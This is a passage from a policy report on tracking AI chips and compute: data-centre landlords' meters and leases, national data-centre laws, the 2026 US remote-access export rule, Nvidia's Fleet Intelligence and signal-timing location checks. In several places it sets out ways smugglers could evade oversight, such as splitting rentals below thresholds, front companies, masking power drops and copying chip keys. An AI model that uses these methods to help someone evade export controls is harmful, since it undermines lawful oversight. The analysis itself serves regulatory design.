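A tenant that draws a steady 10 megawatts, all for H100 servers and their supporting equipment, could run about 6,800 H100s at 1,470 watts per chip (10,000,000 / 1,470). The chip alone is rated at 700 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*. Dividing by 700 watts instead would overstate the count, at about 14,300 chips, because it leaves no electricity for processors, memory, storage or networking.

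At the efficiency Heim and colleagues assumed, 6,800 H100s could perform 10^25 operations, the EU AI Act's threshold, in about 50 days and 10^26 in about 16 months. To reach 10^26 in 90 days at the same rate per chip, a tenant would need about 38,000 H100s, which would draw about 56 megawatts. Heim and colleagues' more cautious figure of 60,000 chips implies about 88 megawatts, and a landlord would find it hard to miss a tenant drawing either amount.

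The estimate rises if the tenant has newer chips. Humain's plans imply about 2,300 watts for each Blackwell chip, so 10 megawatts would run about 4,300 of them. If each is as fast as a GB300, together they would equal about 10,700 H100s, over 50 per cent more computing power than the first estimate for the same meter reading.

The position of the meter matters too. A data centre's power usage effectiveness is its total electricity use divided by the amount that reaches the computing equipment. If the meter covers the whole building and the ratio is 1.3, only 7.7 of the 10 megawatts reach that equipment, enough for about 5,200 H100s.

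Drawing 10 megawatts doesn't prove that a tenant is running AI, since ordinary servers, scientific simulations and cryptocurrency mining can use that much too. A monthly electricity total lacks the detail that classifiers need to tell types of computing apart. Chips often run below their rated power, which makes it hard to count them from electricity use. Tom's Hardware concludes that a reliable count would need a physical inventory or some way of tracking individual processors.

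A meter is better at detecting changes. H100 servers commonly hold eight chips, so the tenant in the example would have about 850 servers. If it shipped 400 of them abroad, its power draw would fall by nearly half, and an inspector would have a good reason to visit. The tenant could hide the loss by installing other machines that use as much electricity. The meter would also miss chips that the tenant re-exported without ever switching them on, because removing them would not change its power draw.

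Landlords are therefore a useful source of evidence about where chips are and roughly how many a site could hold. A delivery log, a power reading and the seller's invoice are more reliable together, because falsifying all three is much harder than falsifying one, particularly when three different companies keep them.

### Turning a tenant away

A landlord's simplest power is to refuse a tenant before it moves in. Equinix's contract, for example, does not oblige it to accept an order. In November 2026, Malaysia's investment agency said it would advise data-centre operators not to host or lease space to seven companies that BIS had just blacklisted, including Speedmatrix, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026).

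Landlords have also dropped existing tenants. Bridge Data Centres removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian sites in February 2026, after American authorities opened their investigation. DayOne, a Singapore company that leased 18 megawatts to Speedmatrix, told its lenders it would end the relationship within 90 days, according to people who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* relays their account and adds that DayOne needed to cut ties with Megaspeed to win back investors before selling shares in the United States.

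Both landlords acted after the American government had, so their decisions are evidence that they were willing to follow official warnings, not that they could detect misuse. American banks added to the pressure after Bridge removed Megaspeed, tightening the terms of loans to Bridge's Malaysian operations to limit their own legal exposure. A regulator may get quicker results by warning a landlord's banks than by relying on the landlord to investigate a paying tenant.

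Evicting a tenant can make its chips harder to oversee. A tenant with 18 megawatts could run about 12,000 H100s, at 1,470 watts each, and if it loses its lease it has to move them elsewhere. The next landlord may keep worse records, or the tenant may move the machines into a building it owns. Investigators who want to count the chips need to do so before the machines leave, so a landlord should warn them before it ends the lease.

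Equinix's contract allows it to stop customers from removing their equipment only if a bill is still unpaid ten days after a notice, or if the account is overdue at least twice in six months. The contract contains no similar power over customers suspected of smuggling. A law or court order could require landlords to hold suspect machines for a short time, which would probably help investigators more than an eviction would.

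### Cutting the power

A colocation operator can cut off a tenant's service, but its contract limits when it may do so. Equinix must normally give a customer 30 days to fix a serious breach, and up to 30 more if it can't be fixed in that time. It can act faster if the customer's equipment creates a fire risk or interferes with the building. The customer then has an hour to stop the problem, offer a plan or let Equinix deal with it before Equinix may suspend service.

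The *Acceptable Use Policy* gives Equinix more discretion. It forbids illegal activity and anything Equinix believes is likely to damage its business or reputation, and it allows Equinix to suspend customers who break the rules. A tenant using smuggled chips would probably be in breach, and so might one legally training a dangerous model, if Equinix believed this was likely to damage its reputation. However, the customer's contract overrides the policy where the two conflict, so a large tenant could negotiate stronger protection.

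Whole-building tenants probably already have that protection. Bishop and Kuschel note that these tenants may ask for extra notices and more time to correct a breach. The landlord's right to end the lease, even after a default, is a major point of negotiation.

Cutting a tenant's power also carries practical risks. A customer with redundant power has two separate circuits, and staff would have to cut both. Equinix promises such customers less than 26 seconds without power a month. A sudden cut could corrupt data, and if the tenant were a neocloud, hundreds of its customers could lose service because of one. An orderly shutdown would be safer, but the tenant would have to carry it out because the landlord doesn't have the passwords.

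### Inspectors and records

Landlords can let inspectors into a building more easily than they can give them useful information. The confidentiality terms in the Equinix contract exempt disclosures required by a law, a court or a government body. Equinix also reserves the right to cooperate with investigations and reveal a customer's identity. Inspectors could use the landlord's entry logs and shipping records, but they would need the tenant's help or their own legal powers to examine what is on the servers.

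Malaysia's trade ministry made routine visits to data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. The ministry later clarified that these visits did not clear the company of wrongdoing. Without an earlier inventory or a record of removals, an official who sees servers in a cage can't tell whether anyone removed others the month before.

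Equinix's shipping rules would provide such a record at its own sites, but they do not require staff to send it to a government. Other landlords may not keep one. According to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, said that most Malaysian operators had confidentiality agreements with their clients and had never had to disclose customer information. A legal duty to report removals would require landlords to keep the records. They could then share them without breaking their contracts if those contracts had an exception like Equinix's.

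### Laws that reach data centres

Malaysia's planned law comes closest to using landlords to track AI chips. On 12 November 2026, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centres would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. The government also wants to know where each site is and which operators and hyperscalers are behind it. Johari said some companies had rented space in Malaysia, imported chips and later re-exported them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026).

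The plan is not yet law, and the government expects to introduce a data-centre bill in parliament in 2027. The disclosure duty would cover only chips subject to US export controls, so a site full of Huawei chips might not have to declare them. Johari has not said whether operators would have to give chip models and serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect sites.

It is also unclear whether the duty to disclose would fall on landlords or tenants. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) describes disclosures by companies that apply to build data centres. But Speedmatrix, which rents its space, imports its own servers and chips. If the law makes landlords responsible, they will need their tenants' import figures, and officials should compare those figures with customs records. Malaysia already requires a re-export permit from whoever ships the chips,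 which would often be the tenant.

Malaysia also plans to charge data centres for electricity capacity that they reserve but don't use. A company that reserved 100 megawatts and used 50 would pay for all 100. The main purpose is to stop companies from tying up the country's power supply, but the charge would also make it more expensive to keep an idle site as cover for smuggling.

Singapore's parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill in October 2026. About two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres will need licences under the law, according to *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026). The regulator can fine a company up to S$1 million or 10 per cent of its turnover in Singapore. The law's aims are security, resilience and energy efficiency, but the government could later add reporting on AI chips to the licence requirements.

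The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive already requires owners and operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use every year. That is enough power for about 340 H100s, far fewer than a frontier cluster contains. But the reports cover whole data centres, so a colocation operator's report may not separate one tenant's use from another's. An annual figure could also arrive months after a training run had finished.

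The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would treat data centres as essential services and have Ofcom, the communications regulator, supervise them. It would cover those with at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment, or 10 megawatts if a company uses the site solely for its own IT, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government proposed an amendment on 19 October 2026, so the bill had not become law by then.

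In a shared British data centre, the bill's duties would fall on the colocation operator. A neocloud that rented a cage there could have separate duties as a cloud provider, since the existing regulations cover cloud services. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed adding a "kill switch" that would let the state intervene if an AI model malfunctioned or someone turned it into a weapon. The government resisted the proposal, so the bill is unlikely to give Ofcom a general power to stop a tenant's AI work.

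| Law | Status in late 2026 | Which sites | Who has the duty | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia's data-centre bill | Due in parliament in 2027 | No minimum size announced | Data centres; the split between landlord and tenant is unclear | Chip imports, electricity use, operators and locations |
| Singapore's Digital Infrastructure Bill | Passed in October 2026 | About two-thirds of 70 data centres | Data-centre operators | Security, resilience and energy efficiency |
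| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | In force | At least 500 kilowatts | Owners and operators of data centres | Energy use |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Before Parliament in October 2026 | At least 1 megawatt, or 10 for a company's own IT | Data-centre operators | Cyber security |

The US remote-access rule also requires data centres to check who owns or controls their customers, though YTL says the rule doesn't affect its colocation services.

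### Owners without a landlord

Landlords can't help with oversight when a company owns both the chips and the building. SpaceXAI, for example, has no colocation operator at its Memphis sites that could log its deliveries or read its meters.

A law can still cover such an owner if it applies to everyone who runs a large data centre. A British site as big as Colossus 2 would be far above the UK bill's 10-megawatt threshold for companies that use a data centre only for themselves. But the records of deliveries, removals and electricity use would come largely from the owner, and the regulator would have to send its own inspectors to check them.

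## The US remote-access rule of November 2026

The remote-access rule gives foreign chip owners some of the duties that other proposals would give to cloud companies. Anyone who holds advanced American AI chips abroad may now need a licence to rent out the chips' computing power, even if the same company owns both the chips and the building that houses them. BIS announced the rule on 15 November 2026, and it took effect four days later. It is an interim final rule, so companies must comply while BIS collects comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

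The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), explaining that it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing export restrictions. It credited the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual credit as a sign that US agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

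### The threshold in chips

The main provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, applies to anyone sending covered chips, or servers that contain them, to a data centre outside the United States. The sender needs a licence if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Companies elsewhere count too if their ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those places, so capacity rented through a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary counts towards the threshold.

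National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts the threshold into a number of H100s. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. Dividing the threshold of 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so a data centre can provide these companies with up to 757 H100s without reaching it.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
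|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The threshold is far below what a frontier developer needs. At the efficiency Heim and colleagues assumed, 757 H100s would take nearly 15 months to perform 10^25 operations and about 12 years to perform 10^26. They would draw about 1.1 megawatts, whereas BIS told exporters in its May 2025 guidance to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. The threshold is also less than half the 26.9 million TPP per customer per year that the AI Diffusion Rule allowed for low-volume orders.

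BIS adds together the computing power that all the covered companies receive at a data centre. Suppose an operator in Japan rents 500 H100s to a company in Beijing and 200 to the Singapore subsidiary of another Chinese company. The total is 700 × 15,832, or about 11.1 million TPP, and the operator needs no licence under section 744.24. An Indian start-up then asks for 100 more to train a model for a client in Shanghai. The rule also counts customers that train models for D:5 companies, so the total would rise to 800 × 15,832, or about 12.7 million TPP, and the operator needs a licence before it accepts the start-up.

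Going over the threshold would also affect the operator's other business. The licence requirement depends on which data centre receives the chips, so a supplier that knew about the Chinese customers would need a licence even for chips that the operator meant to rent to Japanese banks. An operator with few Chinese customers may prefer to turn some away so that its suppliers don't need licences.

When applying the threshold, BIS also counts "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and workloads as a single system, so operators can't avoid it just by spreading customers over several buildings. The links can be digital as well as physical. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves D:5 customers from the rest.

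BIS will consider licence applications case by case, so the rule does not ban these rentals outright. It offers no licence exceptions, which elsewhere in export law let some shipments go ahead without an application.

### After the chips arrive

Export controls usually apply when goods cross a border. BIS extends them to installed chips by using an existing category, the "transfer (in-country)", which covers certain changes within one foreign country. Under the new rule, a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one counts as such a transfer, even if the chips don't move.

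If the Japanese operator had bought its chips in 2025 for local customers, it would therefore have the same duty as an operator that bought them in 2027. It would also have that duty if it had bought them second-hand and never dealt with an American company. WilmerHale notes that the requirement applies to anyone who possesses or is responsible for the hardware.

When a shipment needs no licence, the supplier must tell the recipient that a later change to a restricted use will need one, and that the recipient is responsible for getting it (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). This notice should make it hard for the first buyer to claim ignorance of the requirement, but a company that buys the chips later may never see it.

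The duty also applies when the chips are built into a foreign product. US export rules often don't cover a foreign-made product if only a small part of its value is American. Section 744.24 removes that exemption where the seller knows of a restricted use, so a server assembled in Taiwan around American chips remains covered.

### Customer checks by way of the supplier

BIS relies on chip suppliers to find out whom data centres serve. Before selling to a foreign data centre, a supplier must obtain information about the centre's know-your-customer checks and be able to show it to BIS. Those checks should establish whether people or companies in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly own or control any of the customers. BIS wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

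A supplier cannot protect itself by not asking questions, because "knowledge" in export law includes awareness that a prohibited use is highly probable. If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

The rule could change data centres' contracts. An operator that has promised its clients confidentiality, as many in Malaysia have, may be unable to answer its supplier's questions about them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give operators the information they need about their customers' customers. Operators with such contracts will have to renegotiate them if they want more Nvidia chips.

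The arrangement gives BIS some of what the 2024 customer-identification proposal would have provided, and it also covers foreign-owned data centres, which that proposal left out. Its checks are narrower, though, because they cover only links to particular countries. The data centre would pass customer records to the supplier, and BIS might see them only if it asked.

### Existing rentals and recommender systems

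Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to D:5 companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Operators that miss the deadline may "face future export restrictions", which matters most to those still buying chips.

Parts of the transition are unclear. BIS has not defined "significant", though WilmerHale thinks it probably means the same 12 million TPP. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says important questions remain about which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days. A Chinese customer with a five-year contract could lose its computing power in February, and its provider might have to refund any advance payment.

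The rule makes an exception for "commercial recommender systems", the tools that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or posts to show people. The exception doesn't cover systems that generate new content. A data centre can provide a Chinese company with any amount of computing power for a recommender system if the system does nothing else and the supplier files a report with BIS.

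The exception is hard to police because recommender systems can run on the same chips as language models. A company could rent 10,000 H100s to rank videos, then train a chatbot on them overnight. The operator might notice a change in power use or network traffic, but BIS would first learn of the arrangement from a report of what the customer had promised to do.

### The requirement for five countries

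The rule also has a separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that companies will divert chips. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any of these countries or transfer them within it, whatever the chips are for. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries to the list. BIS will judge applications partly on how well the country runs its own export controls and cooperates with American enforcement.

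Recipients headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt from this requirement. In return, the supplier must send BIS a report of each month's shipments by the first business day of the next month. According to National Law Review, the reports list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the transaction date. BIS will therefore receive a running record of the chips that American companies install in these five countries, which it does not have for chips installed in the United States.

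| | Data-centre control (section 744.24) | Five-country requirement (section 742.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Every country outside the United States | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |
| What requires a licence | More than 12 million TPP for companies from Macau or D:5 countries | Any advanced chip or server on its way to or within the country |
| American-headquartered recipients | Not exempt | Exempt if the supplier reports monthly |
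| Recommender systems | Exempt if the supplier files a report | Not exempt |

American companies are still subject to the worldwide control despite the exemption. CoreWeave has contracted for capacity in Indonesia and could receive chips there without a licence, but it would need one under section 744.24 to rent 1,000 H100s at one site to a Chinese company. An Indonesian neocloud would need a licence to receive the chips, even if all its customers were local hospitals.

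American cloud companies will therefore find it easier to expand in Southeast Asia than their local competitors will. This may suit a regulator, since American courts can order those companies to produce records. But it also gives the five governments a reason to resent the rule, and BIS needs their help with inspections. BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, tighter licensing and a lower status in the export-control system.

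### Whether computing services are exports

According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in a January 2009 opinion that providing computing power was not an export, and it reaffirmed that opinion in 2014. BIS now maintains that some rentals have nevertheless needed a licence since 2023.

BIS bases this claim on its 2023 restriction on chips "for an entity" headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. It interprets this to include a chip sent to another country on such a company's behalf. In its view, this covers cases where the company bought the chip or was the main remote user of the data centre, with more than 50 per cent of the computing power. BIS says companies that broke this requirement should report themselves.

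The older rule and the new one can give opposite results. If a data centre with 600 H100s rents 400 to a Chinese company, the rented chips total about 6.3 million TPP, which is below the new threshold. On BIS's reading, the data centre needed a licence under the 2023 rule because the customer uses two-thirds of its computing power. Renting the company 4,000 chips from a data centre with 10,000 is far above the new threshold but did not break the older rule's 50 per cent test.

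Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past rentals contestable, and National Law Review mocks them as retroactive. BIS's own statements give the critics some support:

- In May 2025 BIS described supplying cloud companies that train models for Chinese companies as a warning sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence use, as Mondaq reports. If rentals to a data centre's main user had needed a licence since 2023, BIS could have told companies so then.
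- In guidance of May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they still needed licences for chips "for entities headquartered in" D:5 countries or Macau. But it did not require genuine data-centre operators to stop using chips they already had. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes this as a temporary reprieve.
- BIS had backed the Remote Access Security Act, the bill to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the power.

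None of this proves BIS wrong, because the 2025 statement covered training for Chinese companies regardless of how much of a data centre they used. BIS could therefore have believed that a stricter rule already applied to the largest users. But companies that thought their rentals were lawful must now decide whether to report them anyway or stay silent and risk an investigation.

BIS also has to show that it has authority over future rentals. It has long restricted shipments according to their end use, so its power to refuse new chips to a data centre with Chinese customers looks fairly secure. BIS has a weaker case for requiring a licence from an operator that already has its chips and is only signing a new customer, because the operator appears to be selling the kind of service that BIS had said was outside its rules. BIS responds that the use of a controlled item has changed.

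That answer works less well for the 90-day deadline. An operator that has served the same Chinese customer since 2024 hasn't changed anything, and WilmerHale points out that BIS does not identify which prohibition the new licence would lift. If a court struck down only the duties on services, BIS could still restrict shipments, but it would lose much of its power over owners that already have all the chips they want.

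The Remote Access Security Act would supply the missing authority. The House has passed it, but it had not become law by 18 November 2026, according to WilmerHale. Supporters could try to attach it to the annual defence bill, in which senior members of both parties want tighter chip controls. If the act doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. The act would give future licence requirements a firmer basis, but it would do less to settle the argument over rentals made before it passed.

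### First reactions from law firms

Law firms were among the first to respond. They wrote mostly for companies that will have to comply, so their advice focuses on costs and risks. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calls the rule the Trump administration's largest expansion of export controls on advanced computing so far. Holland & Knight expects a significant new burden throughout the supply chain, from chip designers to cloud providers. WilmerHale describes the threshold as "notably low" and expects more companies to exceed it than would have exceeded the Diffusion Rule's limit.

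Katten is more reassuring to data centres in allied countries, which can still buy American chips without a licence if they don't provide too much computing power to D:5 companies. It also warns banks and investors that the rule may affect them. Neoclouds rely on customers' payments to repay their lenders, and some of those payments could stop in February. Lenders may therefore start asking neoclouds about Chinese customers, which would give operators another reason to check who their customers are.

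### Which owners the rule reaches

The rule gives many foreign owners duties like a cloud provider's without requiring any new device on the chip. They must find out who their customers are and who controls them, and must stop serving some of them unless BIS agrees. Unlike validated end-user authorisation, which owners choose to apply for, the rule is mandatory, but its duties depend on where the customer comes from and where the chips are.

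| Arrangement | Does section 744.24 require a licence? |
|---|---|
| Malaysian neocloud rents 5,000 H100s to a Chinese developer | Yes |
| American cloud company rents 5,000 H100s in Spain to the same developer | Yes |
| American cloud company rents 5,000 H100s in Virginia to the same developer | No |
| Humain trains its own model in Saudi Arabia | No, unless it does so for a D:5 company |
| European gigafactory rents 60,000 H100s to a French developer | No, unless the developer works for a D:5 company |
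| SpaceXAI trains Grok in Memphis | No |

In the Virginia case, section 744.24 doesn't apply because chips in an American data centre have never been exported, as National Law Review explains. A Chinese company that lost its computing power in Malaysia could therefore look for it in the United States, where cloud providers still have no general duty to verify their customers. American courts and investigators could reach a provider there much more easily than one in Malaysia, but they would first have to learn about the customer.

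The new rule might not have restricted Shenzhen University's use of Amazon's chips, the best-known example of the problem. If the chips were in the United States, the rule would not have applied. If they were abroad, Amazon would have needed a licence only if the university and other D:5 customers together used more than the equivalent of 757 H100s at the same site or across linked ones.

A Chinese company could also rent 7,000 H100s, 700 from each of ten unconnected data centres, without taking any of the centres over the threshold, provided that none had many other D:5 customers. It would struggle to train one large model on them, because the sites would need to exchange data constantly and would then probably count as linked. Running finished models for the public would be easier, since separate sites can answer different users' questions.

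Owners that use their own chips fall outside the control unless they work for a D:5 company. A state project or private developer with 100,000 H100s can train a frontier model for itself without telling BIS, as long as it met any conditions on the original sale. The rule therefore adds little oversight of the owner-operators that provider-based oversight also misses. When a company rents colocation space for its own chips, the duty fits the tenant better than the landlord, because the tenant controls access to the chips.

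BIS depends heavily on what companies declare, even where the rule clearly applies. The customer declares its owners to the data centre, the data centre passes this on to the supplier, and the supplier keeps the record in case BIS asks for it. A Chinese company could deceive the data centre, the supplier and BIS by setting up a Singapore firm with a local director. Ownership can be hard to verify. For example, outsiders still don't know who controls Megaspeed.

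The checks are strongest when an operator wants to buy chips, because the supplier can refuse to ship. They weaken once the operator stops buying. If the operator takes on a Chinese customer two years later, it must apply for a licence on its own initiative, and it may have no supplier asking about its customers. BIS could learn of the rental from an inspection, an informer or a journalist, but not from a shipment, because the chips would not have moved.

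BIS could gather better evidence by requiring licence holders to meet the reporting and inspection duties it planned for authorised data centres. But those requirements would apply only to operators that had already admitted to serving D:5 companies. To find operators that had not admitted it, BIS would need information from outside the licensing system, such as landlords' delivery records or customs data.

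## Location checks on Nvidia chips and the Chip Security Act

The chips themselves could provide some of the evidence that BIS lacks about foreign data centres. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds based outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers show BIS auditors which Nvidia chips they have and where the chips are. Nvidia also said it would keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

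Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee. Nvidia's board had reinstated him 11 days after he resigned. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he conceded that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia chips to China, but said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed was responsible. He also said Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed because Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments.

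An owner can refuse to let an inspector in. It can also remove Nvidia's software, but the chips would then stop reporting, so Nvidia would know which ones to ask about.

### How Fleet Intelligence works

A data-centre operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server that holds Nvidia chips. The agent collects telemetry (routine measurements such as power use, temperature, how busy each chip is, memory errors and the state of the network links) and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia says in its technical description that the agent can't change a server's settings, and that customers can read the agent's source code to see what it collects.

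Newer chips can also prove their identity through attestation. The chip measures its own firmware and configuration and signs the result with a secret key stored on the chip. Daily or on demand, Nvidia's service compares the measurements with expected values and returns a pass or a fail. A pass shows that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware, but not which model the chip is training.

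Attestation works on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Hopper chips can send telemetry without attestation, so an owner who controls the server could probably fake it more easily.

Nvidia's technical description doesn't explain how the service establishes a chip's location. The service lets customers group servers at the same site into "compute zones". These zones are useful for managing the servers but are not independent evidence of where they are. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech*, citing Reuters, says the software can use the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers to estimate which country a chip is in.

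Nvidia first presented Fleet Intelligence as an optional management tool for customers. According to a Converge Digest report at the time, Nvidia emphasised that the software had no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. The software is free, which removes one reason for a neocloud to resist the new requirement.

Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of AI chip it sells). The world stock of AI chips at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 20 million H100s. 100,000 GPUs would make up 0.5 per cent of that stock if they were all H100s, or 1.25 per cent if they were all GB300s, which are each worth about 2.5 H100s.

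The share is lower now because the stock has grown. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, an October 2026 podcast, Aqib Zakaria estimated that the United States alone had more than 30 million H100-equivalents. Also, some of the GPUs that Fleet Intelligence covers belong to companies that don't have to use it, such as the American neocloud Lambda.

Nvidia has not said when the requirement takes effect or how it will verify locations during audits, according to TecnoAndroid (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties. Nvidia could refuse to sell more chips to a neocloud that doesn't comply, but this would have little effect on a company that already has enough chips.

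It is also unclear whether neoclouds must install the software on chips they already own, and whether G42 and Humain count as neoclouds. A foreign developer or state project that uses all its chips itself seems to fall outside the requirement, even though it has no cloud provider to check on it.

### Timing a signal

A signal-timing check works because no signal can travel faster than light. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, the chip signs the number with its secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. The signature identifies the chip, and the reply time limits how far away it can be.

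Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Because the signal has to go there and back, the greatest possible distance is 100 kilometres for each millisecond of round-trip time.

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 kilometres away. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip can't be there. Even if the signal had travelled by radio, at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, the limit would be 1,500 kilometres.

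| Round-trip time | Maximum distance through fibre | What the Singapore server can establish |
|---|---|---|
| 4 milliseconds | 400 kilometres | The chip is in Singapore or a nearby part of Malaysia or Indonesia |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 kilometres | The chip is not in China |
| 30 milliseconds | 3,000 kilometres | The chip could be in Malaysia, Thailand or southern China |

A busy network or an indirect cable can delay a reply, so a slow reply doesn't prove that a chip is far away. To reduce this error, the server can repeat the test and use the fastest reply. An owner could also delay replies on purpose, but that would only make the chip seem farther away, and a smuggler needs a chip in China to seem closer.

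The trusted servers must be near the chips. Bangkok is about 1,400 kilometres from Singapore, so a signal travelling in a straight line would take at least 14 milliseconds to go there and back. If the real cable route were twice as long, the reply would take 28 milliseconds and could just as well have come from southern China. A regulator would need another server in or near Bangkok to rule that out.

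An undated technical outline, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, draws on interviews with seven academics and cites research that estimated locations with a median error under 100 kilometres. That is accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to tell whether a chip is in Singapore or across the strait in Johor. The difference between Johor and Singapore could matter to Malaysian officials, whose permit rules apply when a chip leaves the country for any destination.

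The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, concluded in its 2024 paper *Location Verification for AI Chips* that signal timing is less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and that it's precise enough for export controls. IAPS estimates that a software-only version would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, or less than $10 per chip if 100,000 chips took part.

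The check depends on the chip's key staying secret. If someone extracted the key from a chip in Shenzhen and copied it to a machine in Singapore, that machine could answer quickly in the chip's place. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising each chip by its physical characteristics instead of a stored key. Their method re-identified GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small tests.

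### CSET's comparison of methods

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, compared signal timing with other ways to find a chip. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published the results in *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), and Tavenner interviewed Feldgoise about them in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026).

The CSET study covers five kinds of method: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software, and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, signal timing, and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to. CSET judged each method on whether it was accurate and secure, and whether a regulator could verify the result and repeat the check.

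Only physical inspections and signal timing met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify. CSET recommends that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets all four.

Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of the two methods. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing in any of them. CSET still recommends inspections as a supplement, particularly to follow up a suspicious result. A chip that stops replying could be in China, broken or in storage, and an inspector could ask to see it.

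Feldgoise told Tavenner that signal timing still has "serious limitations". He expects location checks to give BIS leads and make smuggling more expensive, but says nobody can know how much smuggling the extra expense would deter. The simulations therefore provide better support for choosing signal timing over inspections than for any estimate of how much smuggling either would prevent.

Fleet Intelligence combines inventory software with some form of signal timing, but Nvidia's public descriptions don't give enough detail to tell whether it meets CSET's criteria. It could meet them, at least on chips that support attestation, if the timing measurements are secure. If BIS relied mainly on the inventory reports, it would be using a method that CSET considers insecure.

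### The Chip Security Act

Location checks are now a condition set by a supplier, but Congress may soon require them by law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

Rehman (2026) quotes the main parts of the committee's text in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Advanced chips sent to a foreign country, or transferred within one, would need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether anyone has illegally diverted them. This could be a software, firmware or hardware feature, or a physical measure such as a periodic audit at the approved site. The Commerce Department would choose which methods to accept.

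According to the Argentine news site Infobae, which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, the bill would also let companies submit sworn declarations. These would give BIS little beyond what it already gets from the remote-access rule, which relies on what customers and data centres declare. If the Commerce Department accepted only methods that met CSET's four criteria, companies would have to admit inspectors or use signal timing.

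The committee's version gives the government more time than the original bill did.

| Step | Original bill, May 2025 | Committee version, March 2026 | Latest date if enacted in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a basic mechanism | 180 days | One year | December 2027 |
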